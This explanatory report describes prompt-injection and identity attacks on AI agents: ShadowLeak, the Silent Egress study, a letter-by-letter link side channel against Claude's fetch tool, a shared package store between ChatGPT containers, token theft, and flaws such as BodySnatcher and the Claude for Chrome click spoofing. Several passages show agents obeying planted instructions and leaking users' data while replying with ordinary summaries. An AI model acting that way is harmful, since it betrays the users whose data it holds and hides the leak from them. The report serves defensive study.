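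In 2026, Microsoft fixed another leak in the same product, this one requiring one click on a link. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes it much as it described EchoLeak, as command injection that could disclose information over a network, and lists it as fully mitigated. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports no active exploitation and tells administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Bing was on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, so the data may again have left through a Microsoft service that the policy trusted.

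### Requests that never touch the customer's network

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so a company that logged its web traffic would have had a record of it. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, left no such record. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and reads accounts the user has connected. In Radware's demonstration, the connected account was Gmail.

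Radware's researchers hid instructions in an email. When the user asked the agent to research her inbox, it read the email, collected personal details from other messages and put them in the address of a web page, which it opened with its browsing tool. The request left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, so the content policy in the user's browser didn't apply. A filter on links or images in the reply wouldn't have helped either, because nothing had to appear there.

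The customer's firewall would have shown an employee using ChatGPT. The traffic between OpenAI and Gmail, and between OpenAI and the attacker, never crossed the company's network, and neither did any data that a monitor there might have recognised. The user had connected her mailbox through a valid grant, so Gmail would have treated the requests as authorised. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published its findings. Until then, a company could have protected itself by disconnecting the mailbox, but it could not have monitored for the attack because only OpenAI had that traffic.

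### Measuring leaks at the network

A tester who reads only the agent's replies will undercount successful attacks if data can leave without any sign in the reply. In *Silent Egress*, from February 2026, Lan and colleagues counted requests arriving at a simulated attacker's server. They built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and programmed it to fetch a preview of any web page the user mentioned. The user always asked it to summarise a page. A second server supplied pages with planted instructions telling the agent to send out a secret from its context.

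The tests covered 16 combinations of three factors, with 30 runs of each, for a total of 480. The instruction was in the page's title, its description (which browsers don't display), its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through a chain of redirects, and it had to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

| How the agent had to send the secret | Runs | Runs in which a request reached the attacker's server |
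|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one request | 240 | 238 (99%) |
| In four pieces | 240 | 185 (77%) |
| All runs | 480 | 423 (88%) |

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent replied with an ordinary summary that showed no sign of the attack. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text caused the requests. Neither the instruction's position on the page nor the redirects made much difference when the agent sent the secret whole. Splitting the secret made the task harder for the model and the leak harder to spot. The share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%.

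These figures count any request that reached the server, so the 77% for split secrets doesn't mean the attacker got the whole secret that often. The set-up also favoured the attacker, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers gave the model the secret, limited the operator's instructions to little more than how to call tools, and passed in the page's text unfiltered. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse, because they follow instructions more reliably and use tools better. Ye and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since nearly all the models they tested reliably ignored an ordinary fake request. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to commercial assistants. The finding about replies should apply to them better, because it depends on the agent being able to make a web request without telling the user, and a stronger model can do that too.

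The paper also tested defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs each. With no defence, the agent leaked data in every run. Telling it in its standing instructions never to obey web content reduced leaks to 67% of runs. Wrapping the page's text in tags that marked it as untrusted changed nothing. Doing both reduced leaks to 57%.

Controls on outgoing requests did better, and a list of permitted domains blocked every attempt. But the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's address that was clearly off the list, whereas in EchoLeak the browser's request went to a permitted domain. A filter for suspicious addresses also blocked every attempt. That result is even harder to judge, because the filter rejected addresses containing words such as "steal" or "collect", and the test server's address contained one of them.

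The agent attempted no leaks with a check in place that blocked random-looking text in addresses, and this is hard to explain. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text when the monitoring is active, but the check runs after the model has written a request, so it gives the model no warning. Something else probably differed between those runs and the others.

### Claude's page-fetching tool

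Anthropic had tried to prevent this kind of leak in Claude, its chat assistant. Claude can remember details from a user's earlier conversations and fetch web pages, which may contain planted instructions. Anthropic therefore limited the fetching tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds even if Claude tries to follow a planted instruction. If a page contains an instruction to add the user's name to an address and open it, the tool refuses because the address came from neither source.

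The tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes how Ayush Paul used this exception in July 2026. Paul built a site whose pages offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude that it had to follow them to find the user's profile. Claude followed only links that the site offered and never composed an address itself, but Paul could see which links it chose and so obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

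Each page Claude opened was a choice among 26 links, so it revealed one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). An attacker could get more data from each step by offering more links. Anthropic had stopped the attacker from putting data into an address, but he could still receive it through Claude's choice of addresses. Paul showed the attack only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's, so anyone viewing the site in an ordinary browser would have missed it.

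Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. Claude now can't use the tool to move from one page to the next unless the user or the search tool supplies the address. In principle, attackers with several pages in the search results could still learn something from which one Claude opens, but they control search results much less than they control their own sites.

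### A shared store between separate ChatGPT accounts

In 2026, the security company Check Point found a path between two ChatGPT accounts that did not involve the public internet. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI sets up for the task. Containers for different accounts can't communicate with one another, and they have no direct internet access. But they sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal store.

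According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could also attach notes to items in the store, and every other container could read those notes. Check Point wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. Larger amounts of data went through in pieces.

An attacker could use these notes both to send instructions to ChatGPT and to collect the results. He left instructions in the store and got the victim to use a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. ChatGPT followed the instructions during an ordinary reply and left the results in the store for the attacker's own session to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker received data from the victim's connected Gmail account, while she saw only an answer to her question. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the victim to use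 something the attacker had supplied.

OpenAI had isolated the containers from the internet and from each other, and both barriers held. But it had overlooked that two containers can communicate through a shared service if both can write to it. A container needs to read from the package store to install a package, but it doesn't need to leave data there for another customer's container.

As in ShadowLeak, the customer's controls had nothing to inspect. Gmail sent the messages to an application the user had authorised, and the data stayed on OpenAI's systems until the attacker read it as an ordinary reply in his own account. OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the store out of service, which closed this path. Check Point, which sells security products, warns that other assistants may have the same weakness. TechRadar's report names none, but sharing services between containers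 is common enough that the makers of other assistants should check every service their containers share.

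## How stolen tokens and sessions get around multifactor authentication

In the attacks described so far, the agent misuses its own access on an attacker's behalf. An attacker who copies the agent's token, or the one in its user's browser, can use that access directly. He doesn't have to fool a model, so defences against prompt injection don't stop him.

### From login to revocation

The longer-lived of the mail assistant's two tokens is called a refresh token. The assistant exchanges it for a new access token every hour or so, without involving the employee, until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it (cancels it early).

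After a login, a website gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Some sites keep a record of each session on their servers and use the token to look it up. Others issue a JSON Web Token (JWT), which itself contains the user's permissions and usually an expiry date. Any of the site's servers can check the JWT's signature without consulting a central database.

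After a theft, a site that keeps session records can end the stolen session by deleting its record. But a stolen JWT stays valid until it expires unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens, which brings back the central lookup that JWTs were meant to avoid. Many sites therefore issue short-lived JWTs and renew them with a refresh token.

In a replay attack, an attacker presents a copied token as their own. This bypasses MFA because no new login takes place, which is also why an AI assistant can make requests overnight without MFA. A service can require a new second factor before a sensitive action, but when an assistant works overnight, nobody is awake to provide one.

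### Tokens in an infostealer dump

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords, session tokens and keys from infected computers. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs, and give some away to attract customers. Okta, which sells login services, analysed a batch of logs posted on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. The logs came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. One victim had downloaded a doctored copy of a video game.

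Okta first counted the session tokens that browsers store as cookies. These are its figures for five of the ten providers it lists, with percentages calculated from them.

| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Share not expired | Machines with such a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
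| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

A separate search found 44,791 different JWTs, of which Okta identified 555 as likely logins to AI services. The search also found 2,937 login tokens in an encrypted form of JWT, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to replay it. Across both forms, 1,843 tokens had not expired on the day of the release. The dump also held 24 working API keys for four AI services, including OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

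These counts are an upper limit on what a thief could have used, since Okta checked the tokens' expiry dates but does not report trying to log in with them. Some owners had probably logged out by then, and some providers may have cancelled sessions. Okta also concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but this seems to depend on counting Google tokens, which cover every Google service. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. Still, a thief who wants the mail an assistant can read might prefer the Google token, because it could open the mailbox directly.

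Thieves replay tokens in browsers built to imitate the victim's, and route the connection through another IP address so that the login doesn't appear to jump between countries. Many of them want to use the AI service itself. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), Okta's account for general readers, describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage that wasn't his, and another organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes the same kind of theft from Claude users. Anthropic responded by revoking access, removing stored payment methods and refunding the victims.

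The known losses are mostly financial, perhaps because a bill is hard to overlook. An attacker in a hijacked assistant session could presumably also read the user's past conversations and search any connected mailbox, neither of which would appear on a bill.

### When the user approves the attacker

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application and persuades a user to approve it. The user logs in on the genuine site, passes MFA and clicks Allow on a genuine consent screen, and the login service then issues a token to the attacker's application. Passkeys don't prevent this. They stop an attacker from collecting logins on a fake page, because they work only on the site that created them, but in consent phishing the user logs in on the genuine site.

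Okta's *Why attackers keep winning with consent phishing* (2025) describes an extortion campaign that began by February 2025. Callers posing as technical support talked employees into authorising an attacker-controlled application named "Salesforce Data Loader". The application could then copy whatever each employee could see in the company's Salesforce account. The campaign hit several organisations with well-funded security teams.

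Okta blames the unrealistic expectations that users can tell a harmless application from a hostile one on a consent screen with little information, and that administrators can vet every connection by hand. Okta's security team has blocked thousands of applications that asked for access to just one of its main office platforms, and the average large company has more than 200 core applications.

For years, most business platforms let any user approve any application. Microsoft and Salesforce announced tighter defaults for late summer 2025. Okta proposes going further by having a company's login service decide which applications and agents may connect to which others, so that employees could approve only what an administrator had already allowed. Okta sells login services and would profit from this, but its proposal would leave the decision to someone with time to investigate. It may also slow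 down employees who want to try a new agent, and some will look for a way around it.

An attacker can also invite employees into his own account. In June 2026, staff at Push Security, a browser security company, received emails inviting them to join an OpenAI organisation called "Push Security Inc". The emails passed every authentication check because OpenAI had sent them from its usual address at the attacker's request. They included a one-line warning that the inviter's domain, gmail.com, didn't match the recipient's.

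Jennings (2026), in *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023*, describes accepting an attacker's invitation to join an organisation to see what would happen. He joined with one click, without a password or second factor, in a browser where he wasn't logged in to ChatGPT. The attacker appeared in the organisation under the name of Push's chief executive. The attacker had also made every invitee an owner and attached a payment card, which Jennings suspects was stolen, so an employee could have started work without asking anyone about billing.

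Jennings thinks the attacker wanted employees to use the account for real work so he could see what they put into it. Nobody else at Push had joined, so this is a guess, though it would explain the card. MFA protects an employee's account from outsiders, but here the employee would have been giving the outsider company data herself. If she had then connected her mailbox, she would have passed MFA for that as well.

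Push's customers reported similar invitations. According to Jennings, the security company Kaspersky found in January 2026 that scammers were abusing the same feature more crudely, by writing fake renewal notices into the organisation's name so that OpenAI's mail system would deliver them. He suggests that platforms make customers prove they own a company's domain before using its name. OpenAI already requires this proof before an organisation can set up its own login page, and he thinks that prevented a worse attack.

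### Vendors that hold many customers' tokens

A hosted agent's vendor has to store customers' tokens on its own servers so that the agent can work while customers are away. A break-in at the vendor can therefore expose every customer at once.

The largest such case involved Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the security company Mandiant found that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. They used these tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from Salesforce, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft might have affected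 more than 700 organisations.

The attackers did not need to deceive the chatbot, and they exploited no flaw in Salesforce. They searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys that customers had stored in Salesforce records, so one customer's token could lead to systems that had never been connected to Drift. Salesloft at first believed that only its Salesforce connections were at risk. Two days after publishing its report, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised, because the attackers had also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

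The known victims included the security vendors Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. An executive at one affected customer told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others. Trend Micro points to SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer that still lost data, apparently because nobody had cancelled its token when the contract ended.

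In 2026, an employee's sign-up for an office assistant led to a breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The employee had used a work account to register for the assistant, made by Context.ai, and had granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings let the employee approve such broad access. Trend Micro traces the start of the attack to an infostealer infection at Context.ai around February.

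In *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai states that it detected and stopped an intrusion into its cloud environment in March and notified one affected customer. Closing the environment did not cancel users' tokens, and Context.ai learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Workspace.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used the employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read settings that customers had stored in a readable form, some of which contained passwords and keys for other services. Vercel found that this affected a limited subset of its customers. Context.ai's application had hundreds of users across many organisations, any of whom might have been exposed in the same way.

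Vercel advised its customers to turn on MFA, which is sensible for their own accounts. But the attacker got into Vercel with a token that an employee had approved, and another login prompt wouldn't have affected that token.

API keys can be concentrated in the same way. OpenCode, a popular coding agent, offers a web service called Console that lets a team share access to AI models. Console stores each team's OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys on its own servers and uses them on the members' behalf. This is better than giving every developer a copy, because developers can't leak a key they never have, but it puts many teams' keys in one place.

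On 17 October 2026, OpenCode disclosed that someone had got into an old Console system that it was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* cites a TechCrunch report that some developers found unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and that several reported more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised.

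OpenCode called this a "distillation attack", which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Experts TechCrunch consulted doubted that explanation, since the charges would look much the same if thieves had resold the access. Three days after the disclosure, Global Security Mag (2026) noted that OpenCode hadn't explained how the attackers got in. In early November, three more companies that serve software developers disclosed hacks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects these hacks with a wider trade in AI access tokens.

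### Control of the chat account

Some agents store their tokens on the user's computer and receive instructions through an ordinary chat app. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular after its launch in November 2025, can work this way. In *Phishing the agent*, a study for Okta, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested what happens when someone else takes over the chat account.

The researchers' main test assumed that the user had given OpenClaw full access to the computer, including the Keychain, where Apple's system stores passwords. It also assumed that the attacker had already taken over the Telegram account from which the user normally gave the agent orders. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended not to reveal a token in the chat. But OpenClaw treated whoever was using the Telegram account as its owner, and the researchers used the control this gave them to get the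 token through the chat anyway.

A second agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the Keychain because the user had once clicked "always allow". In another test, an agent supplied the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then warned that the token was now exposed and needed replacing. But Claude models often recognised suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have revealed credentials it held.

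These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how often such an attack would work. The most dramatic result, in which an agent entered all its stored credentials into a web form that had asked only for an email address, came from a small model designed to operate without safeguards. But the main finding doesn't depend much on the model. The employer may require a passkey for its own systems, but if the agent that uses those systems obeys anyone who controls a Telegram account, then anyone who can log in to that account can control the employee's computer through the agent.

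### Binding, restricting and revoking tokens

In 2024, Google tried to make browser tokens harder to steal by encrypting the data Chrome stores, but infostealer developers soon found ways around the encryption. Newer measures are designed to make tokens useless to thieves who copy them.

Device-Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie a browser session to one computer. The browser keeps a private key on the device and has to prove to the website that it still holds the key, which a thief who copies the token to another machine can't do. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does the same for applications, which sign their requests with a private key that the server matches to the token. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends mutual TLS, in which client and server identify themselves to each other with certificates.

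Each website has to add support for DBSC, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. Several attacks also still work against bound tokens and sessions. Malware that is still running on the victim's computer can act from there, because the key is on that computer. Binding doesn't prevent consent phishing either, because the login service binds the token to the application that requested it, which belongs to the attacker. Binding helps vendors such as Drift only if an intruder who reaches the tokens can't also reach the private keys.

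A network allow-list restricts the addresses from which a service will accept a token. After the Drift theft, attackers tried to use a stolen token to get into the Salesforce account of Okta, a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes their failure to a rule that accepted connections only from approved addresses. The same kind of rule protected Okta that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier that connects to Salesforce. Okta is describing its own success, but its logs recorded the rejected attempts, and the token was genuine.

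The allow-list took a good deal of preparation. Salesforce had to support it, Drift had to publish the addresses it used, and Okta had to route all its employees through a private network. Okta complains that many suppliers don't offer one. Setting an allow-list only at the company's central login service isn't enough, since attackers look for ways to log in to an application directly. The Drift attackers might have got past the allow-list by sending their requests from inside Drift's cloud environment, if its addresses were on the list. Most of the addresses Google lists as linked to the theft are exits from Tor, an anonymity network.

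Short lifetimes make a stolen access token less useful, but not by much if the thief also has the refresh token, as the Drift attackers did. Okta recommends storing refresh tokens in a keychain or password manager instead of a plain file, which protects them against programs that only search files. The OpenClaw tests showed that this offers little protection when the agent can open the keychain and an attacker is giving it instructions.

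Revoking a stolen token or key stops its misuse, but someone has to notice the theft first. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025, twelve days after the attackers began using them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, took weeks to notice that thieves were using its API keys, and by then they had used about $600,000 worth of AI. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, METR often runs very large experiments, so heavy use looked normal. It wasn't paying for the usage, so it had no rising bill to notice, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on a key. Most providers now let customers cap a key's spending, which limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

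Okta and others are working on a common standard that would let one service warn others of a compromised account and cancel its tokens everywhere. This would have helped Context.ai's users, whose tokens remained valid after the company shut the intruder out. It would not have protected passwords or keys the intruder had already copied. Vercel told its customers that even deleting their accounts wouldn't make them safe, and that they had to replace every exposed key at the service that had issued it.

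## How agent platforms mistake an attacker for a trusted user

Attackers may not need to steal a token or mislead the model if the software around it mistakes them for someone else or lets them do more than their own permissions should allow. Programmers made these authentication and authorisation errors long before agents existed, but an agent can make them much more serious, because anyone it mistakes for its user can ask it to do things.

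### An email address as proof of identity

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to run IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can answer employees who write from outside programs such as Slack or Teams. ServiceNow has to verify that each message comes from a genuine integration and work out which employee wrote it. An integration could identify itself with a fixed secret, and a feature called auto-linking then matched the sender to a ServiceNow account.

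When ServiceNow extended the chatbot to AI agents, it added integrations so that other companies' agents could talk to its own. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that these integrations used the same secret on every customer's system. They also linked a sender to an account by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could write to the chatbot as that administrator. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher.

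When every customer receives the same secret, a single leak exposes it for all of them. An email address doesn't prove who is using it, and most people give theirs out freely. The customer's login page and MFA still worked, but the attacker didn't have to go through them.

AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small problem by itself. An attacker could have written to support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control. The flaw became critical because messages to the chatbot could also start AI agents, including agents that the company had never made available in any chat channel. One example agent, which ServiceNow shipped to every customer that installed the AI application, could create records anywhere in the database. Costello used it to create an account with administrator rights and logged in with it.

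The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello never saw these requests because the replies went elsewhere, but he sent another message telling the agent to go ahead, and the platform accepted it as the administrator's approval. Asking the user to confirm can catch a model's mistake or an injected instruction, but it doesn't help when the platform has misidentified the user. AppOmni adds that requiring everyone to use the company's central login wouldn't have helped much either, since the attacker could have told the agent to open another way in.

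ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. It updated the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install the update themselves. NIST published the public entry, *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and classified it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label fits the example agent but omits the weak authentication through which an attacker would get in. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, the company had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October patch.

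AppOmni warns that customers may have built integrations with the same weakness. It advises them to require a second factor when the platform links an outside person to an account, which would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation step. Changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that does the linking must also carry out the check. AppOmni sells a security product for ServiceNow's agents, so it has a commercial interest in calling BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but customers can follow its advice on the second factor without buying anything.

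### A click that no user made

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read web pages and act on them. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, points out that such an agent has no credentials of its own and works inside whatever sessions the user has open, which may include email, a cloud console and source code. Borah's employer, Akto, sells agent security, but browser agents do work this way. The extension therefore has to determine whether an instruction comes from the user.

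Claude's Chrome extension repeatedly mistook attackers for trusted users in 2026. At first it accepted instructions from any address under claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, and a flaw in it let any website submit prompts as though the user had typed them. Anthropic fixed this flaw, known as ShadowPrompt, but the extension still trusted every script running on claude.ai itself. Other extensions can insert scripts into a page, so a script running there may not come from Anthropic. The security company LayerX reported this problem in late April under the name ClaudeBleed. Shrivastava writes in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that LayerX's researchers demonstrated attacks that shared a user's Google Drive files and sent email from the user's account.

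Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so that they could no longer send Claude their own text. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc with its comments, and calendar. The extension started a task when it registered a click on a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Manifold Security found that the extension did not check this mark. Another extension could therefore generate the click and start the task that reads the user's Gmail. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' point that Anthropic had restricted the requests Claude could receive without changing who could send them.

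By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking" the task runs at once. Manifold scores the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. Manifold's demonstration started the task, but getting the results to the attacker would take a further step. The flaw matters most when a rogue extension has access only to claude.ai, because it could use Claude to start a task in a mailbox that the browser would otherwise keep it out of. An extension with permission to read every site could open the user's mail without Claude's help.

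Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying fault as ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June the ClaudeBleed report was marked as resolved, but The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the 7 July version of the extension and found that the click handler still had no check. There was no patch as of 14 July. Manifold also found that the extension could start in a mode that skips all approvals if the address of its own panel specified that mode. Anthropic treated this as harmless because only the extension can set that address, and it does so only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. That is true today, but a later bug elsewhere in the extension could expose the setting.

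The researchers propose a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts. It would close this route, but an extension that can alter the page could still disguise the button so that the user clicks it herself. Anthropic could avoid both problems by starting the tasks from the extension's own panel, which other extensions can't alter. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes another Claude feature that treated requests from a signed-in web session as authorised by the user. Researchers said in November that it was still exploitable.

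### One agent's editor and every agent in the project

Software from ServiceNow and Anthropic misidentified the person, whereas a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX gave a correctly identified person far too much access. Companies use Dialogflow to build customer-service chatbots, including for banks and health care. Their developers describe a chatbot's workflow in a "playbook" and can add their own Python code to it in Code Blocks. A company can restrict the permission to edit playbooks to a single agent, so it might reasonably give that permission to a contractor who looks after one chatbot.

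Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) shows that this permission could give its holder control of every agent that used Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project (a grouping of a customer's resources). Google ran these agents' code in one shared environment, where code from any agent could overwrite the file that ran the code for all of them. Varonis, a data security company, did this from one agent in its own test project. Its version of the file then handled each conversation. It could copy what users wrote and make a chatbot send any message, such as a request to log in again, and then collect the password.

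The customer's own perimeter wouldn't have stopped the data from leaving. Google sells VPC Service Controls to keep data inside a customer's protected services, but the shared environment was outside that perimeter and had open access to the internet. An attacker could also restore the original Code Block afterwards, so that the console looked normal while the altered file kept running. The customer's logs could show that somebody had edited a playbook, which developers do all the time, but they didn't record the change to the file.

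The Hacker News (2026) notes that only a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account could have used the flaw, which has no CVE. Varonis reported it in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and neither company knows of any attack that used it. A Google spokesperson told Axios that customers need take no action (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). The patch fixed the flaw for all customers but doesn't show whether anyone had already used it, and Varonis says that it and Google recommend reviewing past playbook edits.

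Anyone the company allowed to edit one chatbot could in practice run code on a machine that all the company's chatbots shared. Administrators couldn't see this because Google manages the environment and customers can't look inside it.

### Service accounts shared between agents

Agents that run separately can still expose one another if they act through the same service account. The account must have every permission that any of the agents needs, so the agent that sorts support tickets may be able to read the payroll files that another agent uses. The logs record all the agents' actions under one name. If one agent misbehaves, disabling the account stops the others as well, so an administrator may hesitate to do it.

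Cloud platforms also create their own service accounts, which customers may never have looked at. An earlier flaw in Dialogflow let a developer who could edit one agent's webhooks (the calls it makes to outside services) make those calls with the access token of Dialogflow's own service account. According to *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, this extended the developer's access from one agent to the whole project. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025.

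Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. Google gave the service account behind a deployed agent broad permissions by default, so a customer could be exposed without making a mistake. By compromising that account, the researchers got privileged access to data in the customer's project and to restricted source code in one of Google's own projects.

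### What MCP leaves to developers

MCP leaves these decisions to thousands of developers, because each one who offers tools through a server must decide who may use them. Freestone (2026), in *AI Agents Are Creating a New Enterprise Security Gap*, relays an analysis of the protocol's 2026 revision by Akamai, which sells web security and delivery services. Under the revision, a server keeps no memory of a connection, and each tool call arrives on its own. Maxim Zavodchik of Akamai concludes that the protocol leaves security entirely to developers. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, a data security vendor, and his article appeared on 3 July. The revision is dated 28 July, so Akamai presumably worked from an earlier text.

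Dropping the connection's memory leaves no session for an attacker to take over, but the server then has to check the caller on every call instead of once per conversation. If a job takes several calls, the developer also has to give the caller a reference to the earlier ones and make sure nobody else can use it.

The protocol does provide some help. The July revision requires the agent's software to verify which login service issued a code. The 2025 specification already told servers that use OAuth to reject tokens meant for another service, so that a calendar token couldn't open the mail. But it made authorisation optional and acknowledged that the protocol can't enforce its own principles on consent and access. That limit seems unavoidable, because no protocol can inspect the code at the other end. Critics and maintainers disagree about how much more the design could have done.

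Developers therefore choose whether their server requires a login and which users may call which tools. They also choose whose authority a tool uses when it runs, which is easy to overlook. A server may check the caller's identity carefully and then query the company's database through a single service account that can read every record. If the developer forgets to filter the results by caller, the server becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and any employee's agent can retrieve everyone's data.

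### Naming the agent as well as the user

Several proposed remedies start by giving each agent its own identity. Borah recommends a version that an individual can set up in a few minutes, keeping email, cloud consoles and source code out of the browser profile an agent uses. A company that registers each agent separately can give it narrow permissions, identify its actions in a log and switch it off without affecting the others. But an agent with its own app-only access isn't subject to its user's limits, so an employee who can't open a file could ask the agent to open it for her.

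A token that names both the user and the agent deals with this, if the service receiving it allows only what both of them may do. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has had a format for such tokens since January 2020. Its OAuth token exchange standard lets a login service swap a user's token for one that names her as the subject and the program as the "actor" working for her. When one agent hands a task to another, the new token can also list the earlier agents, but the standard tells services to ignore them when deciding on access. A service would therefore treat a request the same way whether or not a compromised agent had started it.

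Token exchange is a published standard, but login services and applications don't have to support it. Proposals to adapt OAuth to AI agents, for instance by naming the agent when the user gives consent, reached the IETF in 2025 as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no formal standing. NIST's project on agent identity had not yet produced guidance. A company that wants tokens that name both the user and the agent now has to rely on token exchange where its suppliers support it, or on one vendor's own scheme.

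The remaining proposal is to check each action as the agent takes it. Freestone cites research by Orchid Security, an identity company, which argues for this because agents keep acting long after the login that authorised them. The check can depend on what the agent is about to do, such as creating an administrator or reading a calendar, and can lead to a refusal or a request for more proof. The company using the agent has to write the rules, and every check that needs a person slows the agent down.

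Applied to the flaws at ServiceNow, Anthropic and Google, the remedies would have had uneven results.

| Remedy | BodySnatcher | Claude for Chrome | Rogue Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity with narrow permissions | Would have limited the damage, if the agent itself had no right to create accounts | Would limit the damage, if the agent's browser profile held no mail or files | No help, because the agents shared an environment whatever their identities |
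| Token naming user and agent | No help, because it would have named the impersonated administrator | No help, because both names would be correct | No help, because the altered file read conversations directly |
| Check at each action | Would have worked, if creating an administrator required a fresh second factor from the real one | Works if a person must approve and a script can't do it for her | Could have blocked the outgoing data, but not the false messages |

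A token that names both the user and the agent would not have stopped any of the three attacks, although it is the remedy closest to a finished standard. It helps a service decide what an agent may do for a correctly identified user, and it makes the log more useful. ServiceNow needed a better way to verify users' identities, and Google needed to isolate its customers' agents from one another.

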